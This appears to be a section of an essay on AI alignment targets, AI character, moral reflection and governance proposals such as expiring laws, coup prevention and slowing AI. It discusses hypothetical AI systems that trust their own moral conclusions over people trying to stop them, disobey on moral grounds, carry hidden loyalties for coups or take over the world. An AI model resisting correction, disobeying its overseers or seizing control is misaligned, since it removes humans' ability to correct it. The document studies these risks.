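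Aligning AI with people may be too difficult, and people may misuse systems that help them or ignore good advice. Cotton-Barratt thinks it could be easier to align AI with the good, because he suspects that moral reflection is simpler than the full range of human values. Forethought gives the related reason that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct itself over time, but an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. Aiming for a good enough method would then leave more room for error than aiming for a good enough set of values.

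An AI that aimed at the good would still need a starting point. Its designers could give it examples of what people value, as parents do with children, but they might leave out something important. Or they could point it towards the values of "evolved social intelligence", meaning whatever creatures that evolved to live together tend to care about. Cotton-Barratt doesn't know how to do this, and such creatures might not share our morality even after reflecting.

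The greatest danger is that mistakes under this target might be hard to correct. People can step in when a corrigible system makes a mistake, but a system that trusts its own moral conclusions might keep going, and it would judge that the people trying to stop it were making a moral error. Cotton-Barratt thinks it might be fairly easy to train systems to reflect well in simple cases, but he has no idea how anyone could become confident that this training would still work in a superintelligence. The plan also relies on AI systems converging with humans, so it is a poor choice if humans converge only with each other.

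He therefore suggests using moral reflection as a backup. Designers would try to align AI with people, but also give it the beginnings of a moral education in case it ended up in control. Let p be the chance that alignment with people succeeds, and b the share of failures that the moral education would rescue. If rescued futures are as good as the others, the education is worth adding as long as it lowers p by less than

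b(1 − p) / (1 − b).

If the backup would rescue a tenth of failures, for example, it would be worth having as long as it lowered p by less than about 2.2 percentage points when p is 80 per cent, or about 7.8 when p is 30 per cent. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's view that the backup becomes more attractive the harder it is to align AI with people.

A moral education might well lower p, since an AI with moral motives could decide that it ought to disobey. This difficulty worries him most. Other difficulties are that nobody yet knows how to provide such an education, and that companies would have to accept the extra cost. He had thought about the idea for a couple of years without deciding whether it was good. Given how small the acceptable loss is when p is high, moral education seems worth studying but not yet building into powerful systems.

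### AI character

Companies already have to choose something between these two targets when they decide how their AI systems should behave. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill describes a range. At one end is a hammer, which its owner can use to drive in a nail or hit someone on the head. At the other end is an AI with entirely its own goals, which helps people if they pay it or if it happens to want to. Today's systems are some way from the hammer, because they refuse to help with things like designing smallpox.

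MacAskill would go somewhat further. He wants AI systems to have "prosocial drives", so that they encourage users to reflect on their values and consider other people, without promoting a particular moral view. Someone who asked for help with a narrowly selfish plan might get it, along with a question about who else the plan would affect.

He thinks this matters partly because a handful of people at each AI company set the dispositions of systems that advise millions of people and may eventually do most of the world's work. He is also concerned about rare but important moments, such as a constitutional crisis in which machines trained only to obey would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do. Another such moment is when AI systems help design their successors, because their character could then influence that of superintelligence.

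Wiblin objects that many people would find it creepy to ask a machine for help while wondering how it was trying to improve them. They might accept this from a system whose values they liked, but not from one trained by people with very different philosophical commitments. MacAskill replies that some nudges are better for users by their own standards, if they are able to reflect. But as with Carlsmith's idealised selves, somebody has to decide what the user would want on reflection, and here the company would decide. In the persuasion experiments, people also couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones. A system that openly disagrees with its user is therefore much safer than one that quietly slants its answers.

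Character might also matter if alignment fails. Forethought suggests that an AI that cared about people a little might take over without violence, leave them to run a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system. What it did with those resources would depend on its other values. MacAskill would like AI systems to be morally uncertain and to promote the good de dicto (whatever the good turns out to be), but he doubts that companies will train them this way. He expects companies to prefer systems whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and says fear of losing control strengthens this preference.

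Another trait he recommends is caution about risk. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values money in proportion to the amount, nobody can buy its cooperation for less than $500 trillion. But if its satisfaction from x dollars is

x / (x + 1,000,000),

it would rather have any guaranteed sum above $1 million than try to take over. MacAskill compares this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have a lot to lose. He suggests paying AI systems for their work and offering rewards to those that reveal they are misaligned.

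The AI would have to believe the offer, though. It can't sue a company that breaks its word, and it might suspect the offer is a test, since people control almost everything it sees. MacAskill proposes independent institutions to guarantee the deals, and a phrase that companies promise never to use deceptively. Such deals could reduce the risk of takeover while AI systems are still fairly weak, but an AI that was certain to succeed in taking over would have no reason to accept one.

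### Solving alignment first and leaving reflection until later

Someone could grant that reflection matters and still argue that it can wait. We need safe AI before powerful AI arrives, but moral philosophy has no such deadline. If people stay alive and in control, their descendants will be richer and more knowledgeable than we are, and will have far better advisers. Anything we conclude now about distant galaxies would probably not help them.

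People who prefer to work on preventing extinction often add that they distrust their own values. In his *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the EA Forum, Toby Tremlett writes that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, and that he is more comfortable ensuring there is a future than shaping it. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises the wash-out objection, asking whether the case for working on better futures depends on lock-in happening soon.

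MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely than extinction this century. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. MacAskill added that early choices can matter without being permanent, and compared this to one billiard ball moving another. A decision this decade about who owns digital minds might not last, but it could influence a later constitution that does.

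Alignment also raises the question of values immediately because, as Forethought points out, whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whose orders it will follow or what constitution it will obey. The obvious answer is to give the final say to the project's governing board. If superintelligent labour then becomes almost the whole economy, the board could turn into something like a world government and decide for itself whether to share its power. People who solve alignment and leave everything else for later may therefore be leaving it to the board.

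Later people may also not act on what they learn. Under plurality voting, which many democracies use, a candidate with 40 per cent of the vote can beat two similar candidates with 30 per cent each, even if everyone who voted for those two would prefer either of them to the winner. Researchers have known of better methods for decades, but Forethought says major institutions have hardly adopted them, because a new voting system changes who has power. Superintelligent advisers could recommend better procedures and meet the same resistance.

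These replies don't justify choosing the future's values now. Tyler John, another participant in Tremlett's symposium, described a view he called cynical and oversimplified, that trajectory changes are just long-term power grabs by people with certain values. When Maxime Riché suggested giving superintelligent AI the goal of working out which goals to pursue, Tremlett doubted that anyone could reliably give it any values. The argument for waiting is strong for moral conclusions, which people can revise later, but weak for decisions about who will be in charge and how they can be removed, because a mistake in those decisions could prevent later revisions of any kind.

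### A vote among people interested in the question

Tremlett's thread was part of the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Forum users marked on a scale how far they agreed that an extra worker or donor would do more good by making extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. The respondents were self-selected, since they had chosen both to use the Forum and to vote.

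They also disagreed about what the statement meant. It referred to "our extinction", and a footnote defined "our" as intelligent life originating on Earth, though one voter ignored the footnote. Under this definition, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation might not count as causing extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work would then count as improving futures without extinction. In the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense this century at much less than 1 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90 per cent without a well-enforced moratorium, partly because he doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

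The voters' reasons are more useful than their positions on the scale. In Tremlett's thread, a user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Derek Shiller thought this work was neglected because few people are considering how to reach a worthwhile future. Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the question because so much work affects both goals. Another user complained that the debate would alienate people over a distinction that separates few real projects.

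In January 2026, forum users voted on a topic for their next debate. One option was the statement that, if we avoid existential catastrophe, the vast majority of future value depends on a comprehensive reflection process. It received 20 points, compared with 59 for an option about democratic backsliding (Tremlett, *Vote on our next debate week*, 2026). The vote measured what people wanted to discuss, and someone who thought the statement obviously true might not have voted for it.

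### Proposals and the evidence for them

MacAskill says that his practical proposals "aren't deeply vetted", and he expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

Deliberative AI is meant to help people find their errors. Forethought would like AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and policy advisers to arrive sooner and reach the people making important decisions. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because governments are slow to buy new technology and officials may not trust it. He suggests an independent agency to rate AI models on how well they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Donors could also pay for AI to do large amounts of research on strategy and philosophy as soon as it is good enough. That research might inform choices made during the fastest period of AI progress.

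The experiments on AI mediation and persuasion suggest that AI can change people's minds, but not that it makes their beliefs more accurate. The rating agency is therefore one of the better ideas, because it would reward informing people rather than merely persuading them.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., February 2026) describes more specific tools. Some would help people find errors by showing where a claim came from, tracking how often a speaker has been right, or marking sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes forecasts that would be as good as those of the best human forecasters and as easy to get as a web search.

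Others would help people act as they already think they should. A "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn someone about to do something they might regret. This could help with the motivation a good reflective process needs, although it would mostly help people who wanted to be warned.

Coordination tools address a different weakness. The ten fishing towns knew they should catch less, but none could trust the others to do the same. An automated negotiator could find a division of the catch that every town preferred to an empty lake. A trusted monitoring system could check each town's boats without revealing to the other towns where those boats fish. Such tools would give people some of the practical authority that the towns lacked, and would be useful even if nobody's values converged.

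Forethought describes these as early sketches and expects the real technologies to look quite different, so they are evidence of what people might build but not of its effects. An inexpensive test would be to give the monitoring system to some groups that share a resource but not others, and see which groups keep their agreements.

Making commitments explicitly temporary would let people correct mistakes later. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every twenty years. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. If AI makes society change very quickly, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

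Forethought's main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is good evidence that temporary terms can make an agreement easier to reach, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show that the final terms were better.

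Expiry dates can also end good rules. Over a thousand years, a law with a twenty-year term needs fifty renewals. A good law with a 99 per cent chance of renewal each time has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting that long, while a bad law with an 80 per cent chance each time has about one chance in 70,000. But if people can't tell the two apart and renew each with a probability of 95 per cent, both have about an 8 per cent chance. So temporary commitments work best when people already reflect fairly well, and a society might sensibly make it harder for a rule protecting open debate to expire.

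Work against autocracy protects the distribution of power, on which both correction and trade depend. Forethought summarises a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help someone stage a coup. A leader might have AI systems loyal only to him, someone might hide a loyalty in them, or a small group might have sole access to the best systems for strategy and hacking. Possible defences include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several companies. The reasoning is plausible because past plotters needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and obedient machines could replace both.

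In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would be a safer builder of superintelligence than any one of them. If five democracies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.03 per cent. The real chance is higher, because the same technology would tempt leaders in every country.

Space governance matters because the first country or company to claim resources in space might keep them indefinitely. Forethought suggests restrictions that would take effect only if needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Few people would object to such a clause now, because most don't expect it to matter soon. If they came to expect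 it, settlement might by then be only a few years away.

The early stages of expansion into space may already favour one country. A podcast described in Forethought's *ForeWord* discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to shut rivals out of space. Spacefaring nations already have the Outer Space Treaty, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break it. There is no evidence yet that a treaty could restrain a country with so large a lead, which is a reason to negotiate before any country gains such a lead.

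### Slowing AI to buy time

All these proposals take time, and slowing AI would give people more of it. Forethought concedes that this is difficult, because a country that slows down alone may let a rival overtake it. But MacAskill thinks the leaders of the United States and China would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months and might remove them from power. The two countries could also watch each other closely enough to respond to cheating. For example, each could limit how many power stations it builds in a year, as long as the other did the same.

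Another plan would give one country or coalition a secure lead, so that it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. Forethought acknowledges that this could leave one entity with enormous power. The plan would be attractive if convergence happens only among humans and alignment needs more time, but much less attractive if the best hope is trade between many powerholders. MacAskill prefers versions that divide power between companies or allied democracies, which would reduce the danger without removing it.

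In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. President Trump said around the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

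A pause like OpenAI's supports reflection only indirectly. Engineers may use the time to make their systems more secure, which helps with survival and alignment. But unless people also use it to decide who will control superintelligence, what people may do to digital minds, or who may claim other star systems, those decisions will be just as rushed when training resumes.
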